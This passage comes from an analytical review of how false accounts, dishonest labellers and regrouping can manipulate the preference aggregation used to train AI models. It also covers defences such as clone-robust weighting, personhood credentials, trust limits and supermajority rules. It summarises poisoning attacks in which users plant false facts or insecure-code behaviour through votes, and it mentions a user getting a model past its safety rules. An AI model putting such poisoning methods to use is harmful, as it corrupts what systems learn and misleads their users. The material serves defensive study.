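When the server screened updates with FUSE, raising the fairness weighting q from 0.5 to 2 lowered MNIST accuracy under the worst attack only from 91.6% to 90.5%. This suggests that stronger fairness weighting did little extra harm when updates were screened, but the test used one seed and 300 rounds of training.

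*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) compares plain averaging with FairFed, which adjusts clients' weights to reduce bias between demographic groups and is not a power mean. The attack aimed to make the model treat those groups less equally. In one setting, a standard measure of bias rose by 16.3% with one malicious client and 25.5% with two under plain averaging, compared with 16.7% and 26.1% under FairFed. When clients' data differed by attribute, as they might between banks in different regions, the increases under plain averaging were 47% and 68%, and FairFed's design made it more vulnerable than plain averaging.

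### What one dishonest labeller can do

Language models learn from people's judgements, so a manipulator would be more likely to misreport preferences than to alter updates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The proof applies to a version of Zhong and colleagues' method that maximises average utility.

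An example with 11 labellers illustrates the construction. Ten of them each gain 0.1 from response A and nothing from response B. The eleventh gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also has an unusual layout, which nobody cares about. The eleventh labeller claims to care about the layout as strongly as the method allows, which adds 1 to B's total. B wins by 1.01 to 1, and the true total utility drops from 1 to 0.01.

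The manipulation in this example works because the honest labellers' preferences are only a tenth as strong as the method allows. If all ten had maximum-strength preferences, one false claim could not outweigh them. The example also assumes enough data to measure every report exactly, so it shows that such manipulation is possible without showing that it is typical.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated too. Suppose one labeller gets a utility of 0.5 from response A and 0.75 from B, while another gets 0.5 from A and 0.375 from B. Max-min chooses A. If the first labeller falsely reports getting no utility from A, max-min switches to B and that labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Earlier sections described the same tactic, with false accounts used to report invented grievances.

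### The price of honest reports

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, a strategyproof method (one that never rewards misreporting) may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of labellers. The limit follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to methods that choose at random.

To get better results, their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It describes responses by a list of features and estimates the weight each labeller gives to each feature. It then takes the median weight for each feature and trains the model to do well under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A labeller who already likes a feature can't move its median from negative to positive by exaggerating.

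If the estimates were exact, a labeller would always do best by answering honestly. With limited data a labeller may gain from lying, but the maximum gain shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers halves it. The proof requires that the model can vary each feature independently, which may not hold for features such as length and detail that tend to rise together.

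The loss in welfare shrinks as more labellers take part, provided that each answers enough questions. The part of the loss caused by estimation error grows in proportion to the number of labellers, so if their number doubles, each must answer four times as many questions to keep this part constant. This part remains even if everyone wants the same thing.

The method can also fail when a minority has strong preferences, because its welfare guarantee depends on the median being close to the average. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4. The average is −1, so a model that maximises total utility should avoid the feature. The median is 1, so the method favours it, and adding labellers in the same proportions doesn't change this.

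False accounts can also defeat the median, just as double voting defeats majority rule, because the guarantee covers what labellers report but not how many times each one does so.

### False feedback from ordinary users

Developers also retrain models on votes from the public. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *LLM Hypnosis* with two 7-billion-parameter models. In the simulation, a single user could plant false facts and fake financial news in a model, and make it write less secure code, using only prompts and votes. A few hundred interactions were enough. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a routine performance test would not reveal the problem.

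Their highest success rates were 97% on multiple-choice questions and 93% on open ones. The researchers achieved these by putting false examples directly into the training data, so the rates are an upper bound on what an ordinary user could achieve. The false examples made up a tenth of a dataset of 2,000, a much larger share than one person would supply to a popular service. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger user base would offer less protection than it seems to.

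There is less evidence from real use. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours in 2016 because it had begun posting offensive tweets. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes the tweets to Tay's interactions with trolls. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a model to bypass its safety rules. Training on that feedback would reward the behaviour, but the user may not have intended to influence training.

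*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) argues that malicious ratings could make a reward model favour particular demographic groups or political entities, but it documents no real case of such manipulation. Its experiments use a public dataset of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

### From false reports to regrouping

Sun and colleagues add clients, Kleine Buening and colleagues change one labeller's reports, and Hillel and colleagues change one user's votes. Together, these studies show that false participants and false reports can change what a system learns, at least in simulations and worst-case proofs. None of them has people regroup to gain influence, so the claim that a group could gain by splitting or merging is an inference from the formulas. The arithmetic is certain for a given objective, but we can't infer from it how much a trained model's behaviour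 would change. Ding and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, is a reason for caution because doubling some people's weights clearly improved their training labels but barely affected the trained models.

Regrouping also works only if the objective uses groups and people can influence the list of groups. Huang and colleagues' method of choosing principles, described earlier, used groups but gave participants no easy way to add one, and its score was not the training objective. False accounts can affect any system that learns from public feedback, even if its objective doesn't use groups.

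## Can discounting similar voices stop cloning?

A developer who can't tell false accounts from real ones could give less weight to accounts that closely resemble one another. If near-duplicates share one portion of influence, adding more of them gains little. Clone-robust weighting applies this idea.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) developed this weighting for benchmarks, which combine an AI model's scores on many tasks and can overstate one skill if several tasks test it. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extended it to any measure of distance. Its main example is a news feed in which a campaign posts many variations of one claim. Weighting people this way goes further than either paper and raises problems that weighting tasks or posts doesn't.

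### Four requirements

A weighting function takes a list of items and the distances between them, and gives each item a share of a total weight of 1. It should meet four requirements:

- Every item gets some weight.
- Symmetric items get equal weight. Two items are symmetric if rearranging the list can put one in the other's place without changing any distances.
- Weights change smoothly. Near-copies get nearly equal weights, and moving an item slightly changes the weights only slightly.
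- A new near-copy takes weight only from its neighbours. Items beyond a set cutoff distance keep their weights, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the copy approaches the original.

Procaccia and colleagues' method for weighting similar responses, described earlier, isn't smooth in this sense. In the example with the square, it gave the near-copy a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025.

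The last requirement allows a copy to reduce the weight of nearby items that aren't copies. A simpler rule would fix the total weight of each cluster of near-copies, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with smoothness. Suppose one item is far from three others that form a tight cluster, so the cluster's total weight is about 1/2. If the three are equally far apart, each gets about 1/6. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as copies, so they get about 1/8 each and the third gets about 1/4. This holds however tight the cluster becomes, so near-copies can get very different weights.

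### Building the weights from a graph

The first paper's method works only in ordinary geometric space and is slow to compute exactly. The simplest version of the Berriaud and colleagues method needs only a list of distances, and has four steps:

1. Choose a radius and connect every pair of items that are no further apart than that.
2. Put two items in the same class if they connect to each other and to exactly the same other items.
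3. Divide the total weight equally among the classes, then divide each class's portion equally among its members.
4. Repeat this for every radius from zero to the cutoff, and average the results.

Averaging makes the weights smooth. With a single radius, a tiny movement could connect two items and change their weights abruptly.

Suppose a list contains three exact copies of one item and two distinct items, and every distance except those between copies is larger than the cutoff. At every radius, the copies connect only to one another, so there are three classes. Each class gets 1/3 of the weight, so each copy gets 1/9 and each distinct item gets 1/3. If all five items had equal weight, the copies would together have 60% of the total instead of 33%.

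Other ways of dividing the weight in step 3 would give the same result here. Without the copies, the three items are symmetric, so each gets a weight of 1/3. An added copy can't take weight from the other two items, because neither is its neighbour, so it must share the original's 1/3. The same applies to the next copy.

### How much can a campaign gain?

Copies that differ slightly gain more, because they count as separate items at very small radii. The next table shows a campaign's total share when all radii count equally. The campaign's copies are all equally far from one another, and the other two items are still distinct.

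| Distance between copies, as a share of the cutoff | 3 copies | 10 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 38% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 67% |
| 1 or more | 60% | 83% | 99.8% |

At a distance of 0.1, the copies' combined share cannot exceed 40%, however many copies there are. The copies can dominate only at the smallest tenth of the radii. At all larger radii, they hold a third between them.

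Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit. Suppose a campaign adds copies of a target item to a list of n items. Let s be the largest distance between the target and a copy, and c the cutoff. Let N be the combined share that the target and all items within the cutoff had before the campaign. For the four steps above, with all radii counting equally,

campaign's share ≤ N + 2n²s/c

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula. A copy and the target can connect to different items only if the radius is within s of the distance from the target to some item. Each of the n items therefore accounts for a band of radii at most 2s wide, so the bands cover at most 2ns in total. At all other radii, every copy joins the target's class and takes nothing from distant items. More copies don't widen the bands, so each distant item loses at most 2ns/c. There are at most n such items, which gives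 the second term.

The limit is useful only when copies are extremely close together. In one of the paper's simulations, a campaign adds 20 variants to a feed of 26 posts, with s equal to 5% of the cutoff. The limit's second term is then 67.6, which is too large to be useful because no share can exceed 1. For a list of 1,000 people, reducing that term to 0.1 would require copies so close together that s is at most one twenty-millionth of the cutoff.

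The simulations are more encouraging than the proof. The campaign took nearly half of that feed with equal weights, but about as much as a few independent posts with clone-robust weights. In random feeds of 30 posts, its share levelled off as the campaign grew, at a value roughly proportional to s/c.

### When people sincerely agree

Suppose a developer uses these weights in a welfare objective and measures the distance between people by what they want from the model. If a million people want the same thing and two others each want something different, the million share a third of the weight, and each of the other two gets a million times as much weight as any one of the million. The weights would be the same if one person held all million accounts, but then they would be right, because there would be only three people.

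The method can't treat these cases differently because it receives the same list of distances in both. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge this problem for news feeds. In their simulated feed, the weighting also discounted six similar posts from independent users.

Discounting similar voices does more harm when the items are people. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that benchmarks don't have to treat tasks equally, whereas equal treatment of voters is essential in ordinary elections. If 999 people agree and one disagrees, clone-robust weights give each side half the total weight. With p = 0 and utilities that trade off one for one, everyone would have a utility of 0.5. Weighting by headcount would instead give each of the 999 a utility of 0.999.

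Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has used a similar discount with real people. It originally divided its subsidies by quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the result. One donation of $100 counts as $100, but 100 donations of $1 count as $10,000, so donors could increase a project's subsidy by splitting their money among several accounts. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a replacement that rewards support from different social groups.

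In the new rule, each project's donors form a group. For every pair of groups, the rule adds up what a project received from people in the first group but not the second, does the same for people in the second but not the first, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. It also adjusts for how each donor divided their money. The project's subsidy is the total over all pairs. If a project's donors all supported the same list of projects, no pair of groups would separate them and the subsidy would be zero, whether they were 200 people or one person with 200 accounts.

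One volunteer who managed funding rounds noticed this effect, saying that when several donors independently agreed on which projects were best, "people who come to that conclusion start getting penalized". All eight managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed still thought the new rule distributed money better than the old one. The researchers didn't interview donors, so the study doesn't show how those who lost influence felt about it.

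An earlier version discounted similarity more strongly. It took an extra square root of a donation when the donor's groups overlapped with the group on the other side of the comparison. Donors had so many groups in common that this shrank every donation, and projects received nearly equal subsidies. Staff, managers and grant recipients worried that they couldn't see how, or whether, the rule favoured good projects.

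Discounting agreement is easier to justify in funding than in a welfare objective. People may donate to help a friend's project without benefiting from it, so a large circle of friends can make a project seem more valuable than it is. In a welfare objective, a second person who wants the same thing is one more person to serve. This distinction matters because *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) proposes using the same approach for public decisions, including decisions about AI alignment.

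Gitcoin also let managers blend the results of the old and new rules. A blend reduces the harm to people who sincerely agree, but it weakens the protection against cloning by the same proportion. Suppose one side has 999 accounts and the other has one. Headcount weights give the larger side 99.9% of the weight, clone-robust weights give it 50%, and an equal blend gives it about 75%. That is about 25 percentage points too low if the 999 accounts belong to 999 people, and about 25 points too high if they all belong to one person.

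### Who decides what counts as similar?

Both papers on clone-robust weighting leave the choice of distance measure to the designer. Berriaud and colleagues say it should be transparent and agreed upon, but people who stand to gain from different measures may not agree.

Suppose there are equal numbers of farmers, nurses and teachers. If the designer measures distance by occupation, each group gets a third of the weight. If the designer measures it by political views, and only the nurses and teachers have the same views, they get half between them. Changing the measure merges the two groups, just as listing them as one group would.

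The weights also depend on the cutoff. Suppose two people are 0.5 apart and a third is much further away. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two similar people together get 67% of the weight. With a cutoff of 1 they get 58%, and with a cutoff of 5 they get 52%. But a very large cutoff removes the protection against cloning, because at radii larger than every distance between people, everyone falls into one class and gets the same weight.

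The available data can limit the choice of groups. Gitcoin first considered grouping donors by public records of the events they had attended and the organisations they belonged to, but only about 20% of donors had published any. It then tried grouping donors who supported exactly the same set of projects. With 10 projects, 512 combinations include any given project, so 512 accounts could all support it and each be in a separate group. Gitcoin dropped that scheme and used each project's donors as a group instead.

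A poor distance measure can even let someone take weight from their opponents. Suppose a system compares accounts by age, region and occupation, but not by their owners' preferences. One farmer has a third of the weight. An opponent opens nine accounts with the same profile, which leaves the farmer with a thirtieth of the weight, and uses the nine thirtieths they gain to support the opposite of what the farmer wants. The first requirement guarantees the farmer some weight, but no particular amount. Measuring distance by preferences would prevent this, because the false accounts could take the farmer's weight only by expressing the same preferences, but it would also penalise sincere agreement most directly.

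### When the copies differ

In the table of campaign shares, three identical copies gained nothing, but three copies that were far enough apart reached 60%. An attacker can therefore replace cloning with a kind of splitting by giving each false account a different set of opinions. The accounts need to agree only on the question the attacker cares about.

Berriaud and colleagues recognise that attackers may place copies just beyond the cutoff. They suggest a cutoff large enough to cover all the posts that still reinforce the same claim, assuming that posts become less persuasive the further they are from that claim. This defence doesn't carry over well to stakeholders, because a false account doesn't have to persuade anyone. As long as it favours the attacker's preferred model, its other opinions can be as unusual as the attacker likes.

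The designer could measure distance only on the disputed question, so that attackers would gain nothing by making their accounts differ on other subjects. But then everyone who sincerely gives the same answer to that question would count as a copy. Including more subjects protects sincere people who differ in other ways, but it also gives attackers more ways to make accounts look different.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows that false diversity is a practical concern. Users write notes on misleading posts, and the system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Like a clone-robust weighting, it gives less credit to agreement among similar people. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) tested the system's core algorithm on past data and found that accounts could build rating histories that made them look different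 from one another, then rate the same note as helpful. Fewer than 10 of these helpful ratings would have been enough to publish up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores.

The test left out X's other safeguards, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed on the live system. The algorithm places users along a single dimension, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Selvam and colleagues explain that adding dimensions might not help, because the algorithm might then treat people as different for their taste in humour or writing style, and count agreement between them as a sign of broad support.

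Requiring agreement between different people can also give a minority a veto. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated users who marked down helpful notes with a particular political slant. When these users made up about 20% of raters, they kept every such note from appearing.

### Looking for signs of common control

A developer could discount accounts only when there is evidence that one person runs them, and ignore how similar their opinions are. In an example from Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field*, 207 digital wallets created around the same time gave similar amounts to one project and nothing to any other. X looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in unusual patterns. Clone-robust weighting can use this kind of evidence if its distance measure compares how accounts behave instead of what their owners want.

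This would spare most people who merely agree, but some would still look suspicious, such as charity members who register and support a proposal on the same day because the charity asked them to. Gitcoin doesn't try to separate such cases. It says the donors behind the 207 wallets would be "really misaligned with the larger community" even if they weren't bots. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* calls the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation fuzzy, and aims to reduce the advantage of coordinating without banning coordination. That may be a reasonable policy for a subsidy pool, but in a welfare objective it would make people count for less because they had organised.

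When the evidence is uncertain, a designer could estimate how many people are behind a set of accounts. If there is a 30% chance that 100 accounts belong to one person and a 70% chance that they belong to 100 people, the expected number is 70.3, so each account would get a weight of 0.703. Sincere people would keep most of their influence, but a campaign's influence would no longer be limited. A million accounts with the same odds would count as about 700,000 people, even if one person ran them all.

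Random selection doesn't require the developer to judge similarity. X now asks a sample of users to rate each note, and withholds the note if the score from their ratings is very different from the score from all ratings. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of users would require an attacker to have 100 times as many accounts.

An AI developer could likewise ask a random sample of users for feedback and count their answers equally. This would stop a small set of accounts from concentrating on one question. But if a fifth of all accounts are fake, about a fifth of the sample will be fake too.

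## Can identity checks and rules for recognising groups prevent manipulation?

Random sampling leaves the share of fake accounts roughly unchanged, so a developer who wants a reliable count has to control who is on the list being sampled. Identity checks and similar measures keep fake accounts off the list or limit their influence. But they don't help against splitting and merging groups, because everyone involved is real. For that, the developer needs rules about which groups are recognised in the objective.

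### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing anything else. Each issuer gives each person at most one. If every account had to present such a credential, nobody could add copies of themselves or invent other participants. A real person could still exaggerate their own preferences.

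The issuer needs a way to recognise someone who has already enrolled. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, compares three approaches:

- World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans irises, and by its own count has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026 it launched tools for banks, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.
- Other systems rely on something scarce, such as a phone number or a subscription, but these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user.
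- Governments already keep records of who is who. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and each person's identification data must be unique within that state.

In Porcelli's own design, a person shows their wallet to one issuer, which signs a batch of k tokens without seeing them and so can't recognise them later. A website accepts each token once and learns only that a person is behind the visit. One person can therefore appear as at most k visitors to a site before the tokens expire.

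Counting stakeholders would require k to be 1, which isn't yet practical. Each visit uses up a token, so an issuer would set k well above what a reader needs. The issuer also counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current wallet specifications let users delete one pseudonym and create another, so the limit applies to pseudonyms instead of people. Porcelli notes that voting would need a stable pseudonym for each site, so the site could recognise returning voters without knowing their names. A stable pseudonym would also let a developer link a person's answers over time, which helps in learning individual utilities.

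Accepting several issuers loosens the limit further, because a person can get a credential from each. A developer who accepted World, a European wallet and a phone-based credential could count one person three times. Accepting only the European wallet would exclude most of the world's population, as well as Europeans who lack a suitable device.

### Privacy objections

To check that someone is new, an issuer has to compare them with a record of previous users, and European regulators have objected to how World does this. Euronews (2024) reported that in December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority found that World's procedure posed "fundamental data protection risks" and ordered it to let users have their iris data erased. World appealed the decision, BayLDA (2025), which also orders the Worldcoin Foundation to stop storing iris codes and comparing new users with them until it has met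 other parts of the order. In any such system with a right to erasure, someone who erases their record could enrol again unless erasure also cancels their first credential.

In February 2026 Spain's data regulator warned World's operator, Tools for Humanity, that a planned relaunch in Barcelona might break EU privacy law. The company had argued that the strictest rules on biometric data did not apply because it was checking that each user was unique, not identifying people. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*, the regulator provisionally rejected this argument and said the company should consider whether a method without biometrics would work as well. It also doubted that users fully controlled the data stored on their phones, since they could reach it only through the company's app. The relaunch was then postponed, according to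 MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

*BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design in which later checks would compare users' faces inside a protected cloud server that can access the raw biometric data. World's existing face check runs on the user's phone.

Relying on government ID avoids a private biometric database but gives the state more power. In Porcelli's design, a state that ran the issuer could learn who had obtained tokens, though not which sites they visited, and could stop someone getting more by revoking their identity data. Larkin and DiResta (2025), in *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust*, report that some national systems have raised serious concerns about surveillance and exclusion. Exclusion matters especially for a welfare objective, because people without identity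 documents or phones may be among those the model serves worst.

### Real people with rented accounts

A credential can prove that a person opened an account without proving that the same person controls it. The blockchain project Idena had users solve six picture puzzles in two minutes, all at the same time, so that hardly anyone could pass for several people. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that the tests kept out bots between August 2019 and May 2022, but that operators paid real people to take the tests and hand over their keys. By the end of that period, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. (Nikulin is a founder of Idena.)

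The project had tried to prevent account sales by locking 20% of each account's earnings. Withdrawing that money cancelled the account, so a seller could take the money and leave the buyer with nothing. But operators could get round this by having the original owner return for each test. Rewards of only $2 to $14 every one to three weeks were enough to make this arrangement worthwhile.

If a welfare objective had counted Idena accounts equally, those operators would have held about 40% of the weight. But some of Idena's pools were cooperative, and Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that filtering out people who act like bots can't be separated from the problem of collusion.

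### Making extra identities expensive

Another defence is to charge more for an extra identity than a person can gain from it. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to their number of identities, and each identity costs 0.1. If others already hold three identities, a person with one earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and a person with two earns 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. The second identity adds 1.5 to the person's reward and costs 0.1. By the same formula, profit keeps rising until the person has 14 identities. A price above 1.5 per identity would make even the second one unprofitable.

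The gain from one more identity shrinks as the population grows. With 999 others instead of three, a second identity brings in about 0.01, so a price of 0.1 is enough to deter it. But the reward may grow too. If it were 10,000, the second identity would bring in about 10.

Even a small cost per ballot can make better voting rules possible. When false identities are free, rules that fully resist them, called false-name-proof rules, depend little on how many people support each option. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite earlier work on two-option votes where each ballot has a cost. In that setting, the best false-name-proof rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

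Charging for identities requires the developer to know roughly what influence is worth to an attacker. A company might pay thousands of dollars to steer a popular model, and a price high enough to deter it would keep out most ordinary users. Making each person's first identity free would solve this, but the developer would again need an identity check to tell which identity was a person's first.

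### Limiting influence by trust

Tournesol is a platform where users compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely. Since September 2023, it has used the system described in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) to combine their judgements. Anyone can take part, but an account's influence depends on how much trust the system assigns it.

Trust runs from 0 to 1. An account gets full trust if its owner verifies an email address from an organisation where people can't easily open several accounts, such as the World Health Organization. An address from a public provider such as Proton Mail doesn't qualify.

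Users can also vouch for one another. If a user vouches for v accounts, each receives the user's trust multiplied by 0.8/(5 + v). A fully trusted user who vouches for one account gives it 0.13, and one who vouches for 10 gives each 0.053, or 0.53 in total. The direct total stays below 0.8 however many accounts the user vouches for.

False accounts can pass trust on by vouching for more false accounts, but the factor of 0.8 applies at each step, so the total added can't exceed 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can change the total trust in the system by at most 4 times that user's own trust.

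Untrusted users still get a small say. On each video, users can get more voting power than their trust earns, but this extra power can total at most 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of everyone who rated the video. If 50 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, the limit is 7. A hundred accounts with no trust would then get 0.07 each, and a thousand would get 0.007 each, so either group would hold 12% of the voting power in total.

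Honest newcomers share that allowance with the attackers. If 900 of the thousand accounts are false, they hold 6.3 of the 7 units, and the influence of each of the 100 honest newcomers falls by 90%. The starting point matters too, because people who work for recognised institutions, or know someone who does, gain trust more easily. This may be acceptable for recommending videos, but in a welfare objective it would give less weight to the interests of people without connections.

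Trust weights also protect an inequality-averse objective less than they appear to. Suppose p = −1 and a false account with a weight of 0.007 claims a utility of 0.02. Its pull on the objective, which is its weight divided by its utility squared, is 0.007/0.02² = 17.5, while a fully trusted person with a utility of 0.5 has a pull of 4. A floor of 0.1 on utility would cut the false account's pull to 0.7. Under max-min, trust weights would give no protection. Solidago limits this problem by bounding how far any one user can move a score.

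### Favouring the status quo

A developer who can't identify the false voters can still make it harder for them to change anything. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, study votes on whether to replace the status quo, which in AI training could be the current model. They want a rule with two properties:

- **Safety:** false voters can't push through a change that most real people do not want.
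- **Liveness:** real voters can bring about a change even if every false voter opposes it.

Let σ be the share of voters who are false, and suppose that every real person votes. The supermajority rule adopts a change only if its share of the votes is greater than

1/2 + σ/2

If 20 of 100 voters are false, a change needs more than 60 votes to pass. With 61, at least 41 must come from the 80 real people, so a majority of them support it. If all 80 real people want the change, it passes whatever the false voters do.

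This works only while the share of false voters, σ, is below one third. Real voters make up 1 − σ of the total, which exceeds 1/2 + σ/2 only when σ is below 1/3. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee both properties beyond that limit.

Abstention lowers the limit. If μ is the share of all voters who are real but abstain, both properties are possible only if 3σ + 2μ is below 1. With 20% false voters, fewer than 20% can abstain. (Meir and colleagues give 20% and 20% as a case that works, but it lies exactly on the limit, which their theorem excludes.) The condition allows for the worst case, in which everyone who abstains opposes the change. If those who vote are a random sample of a large population of real people, both properties are possible as long as false voters cast less than a third of the votes. Turnout can be very low. In one participatory budgeting programme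 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible voters took part.

The developer also needs a reliable upper estimate of σ. Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly users were duplicate accounts and 4% were false, which together would put the threshold at 57%. But an organised campaign could cast much more than 14% of the votes on one question. If the developer assumed 20% and the true share was 30%, a change could pass with 31 of 70 real votes.

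Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that the status quo should always be on the ballot, because otherwise the people who choose the options can exclude it. Giving it extra votes is harder to defend when the current model serves some people badly. With those extra votes and 20 false voters against it, a change needs 61 of the 80 real votes, or 76%. A badly served tenth of the population could never win such a vote alone, although an inequality-averse objective might give that group most of the influence.

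### Rules for recognising groups

None of these defences prevents a real group from splitting or being merged with another. A designer who can measure each person's utility can choose an objective that regrouping can't change, but one who has to use group averages needs rules for deciding which groups to list. The table separates published proposals and practices from rules that follow from the formulas for splitting and merging.

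| Rule | What it blocks | Harm it can do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the groups before collecting preferences | Drawing groups around known scores | Overlooks groups nobody anticipated | Follows from the formulas |
| Require a minimum size | Splitting into very small groups | Silences small groups in real need | Published practice |
| Pull small groups' estimates towards the overall average | Exploiting chance differences | Understates real need | Published proposal |
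| Let a subgroup demand separate reporting | Hiding it through a merger | Favours organised groups and can expose members' answers | Follows from the formulas |
| Publish results under several groupings | Reporting only the most favourable list | Gives power to whoever chooses the groupings | Partly published |

Fixing the list of groups in advance stops anyone from collecting the lowest scorers into a new group once the results are known. Membership has to be fixed too, because people who switch groups later can change the averages even if the list stays the same. This doesn't stop someone who can already predict the results when the list is drawn up, for instance from complaints about the current model. The designer could revise the list on a set schedule and measure any new group's utility with fresh data, but a badly served group that nobody had noticed would stay hidden until the next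 revision.

Checking group membership can conflict with privacy, since a credential that reveals only that someone is a person can't show that they are a nurse or live in a rural area. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) allows for credentials that also prove attributes such as age or institutional affiliation. Each extra attribute makes it easier to work out who the person is.

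When every group gets equal weight, a minimum group size limits the gain from splitting but doesn't remove it. Suppose groups A and B have 40% and 60% of the population, and no group may have less than 10%. If B splits into six groups and A stays whole, B's share of the weight rises from 50% to 86%. If A also splits as far as it can, B's share is 60%, which headcount weights would have given without any splitting.

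A minimum group size harms small groups in real need, such as A1, the badly served tenth of the population in the earlier example. A minimum of 15% would keep A1 inside group A, with 16% of the total pull at p = −1 instead of 59%, and its members would have no way to change that.

A minimum number of respondents is less harmful than a minimum share of the population, because researchers can meet it by surveying more people from small groups. Weighting each group by its population then keeps the extra respondents from giving it extra influence. Zhao and colleagues' minimum, described earlier, was a number of respondents.

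Partial pooling, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend, moves each group's estimated utility towards the overall average. It doesn't need a cutoff, because a group's own average counts for more when more of its members have answered. Suppose true group averages typically differ from the overall average of 0.68 by about 0.2, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 40 respondents from A1, its estimated utility would be 0.22, close to the true 0.20. With only five, it would typically be about 0.31, which at p = −1 would cut A1's pull by about 60%. Pooling therefore understates the needs of the groups researchers know least about. The remedy is again to survey more of their members.

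A subgroup that suspects a merger is hiding its low utility could ask the developer to publish its results separately. Reporting alone wouldn't change the objective, so nobody would gain influence just by asking. The developer could count the subgroup separately in the objective only if new data again showed it with lower utility than the rest of the merged group, and then split the other groups by the same criterion.

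The second test matters because many groups may make requests. If 20 subgroups are served as well as everyone else, but each has a 5% chance of appearing worse off by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Requiring each gap to appear in two independent samples reduces this to about 5%. The people most in need may still be the least able to make a request, so auditors should be able to make one for them. Very small groups may also need protection against results that reveal what individual members said.

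**Several groupings.** A developer could extend Wu and Bodhwani's comparison of coarse and fine estimates to check whether the choice of model depends on the grouping. The next table does this for the earlier update that lowered A1's utility from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised A2's from 0.6 to 0.64, using headcount weights and p = −1.

| Groups listed | Current model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.680 | **0.682** |
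| A and B | 0.645 | **0.648** |
| A1 and everyone else | **0.579** | 0.453 |
| A1, A2 and B | **0.571** | 0.451 |

The update wins only when A1 is averaged with other people, which shows that A1 would be worse off under it. The scores should not be compared between rows, since coarser groupings usually score higher. Counting how many groupings favour each model would also be a mistake, since anyone could add more groupings that average A1 with other people.

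A cautious developer could adopt an update only if it wins under every published grouping. Like the supermajority rule, this favours the current model. It would protect A1 here, but anyone who could add a grouping could veto an update, so the developer would have to fix the groupings before seeing the results.
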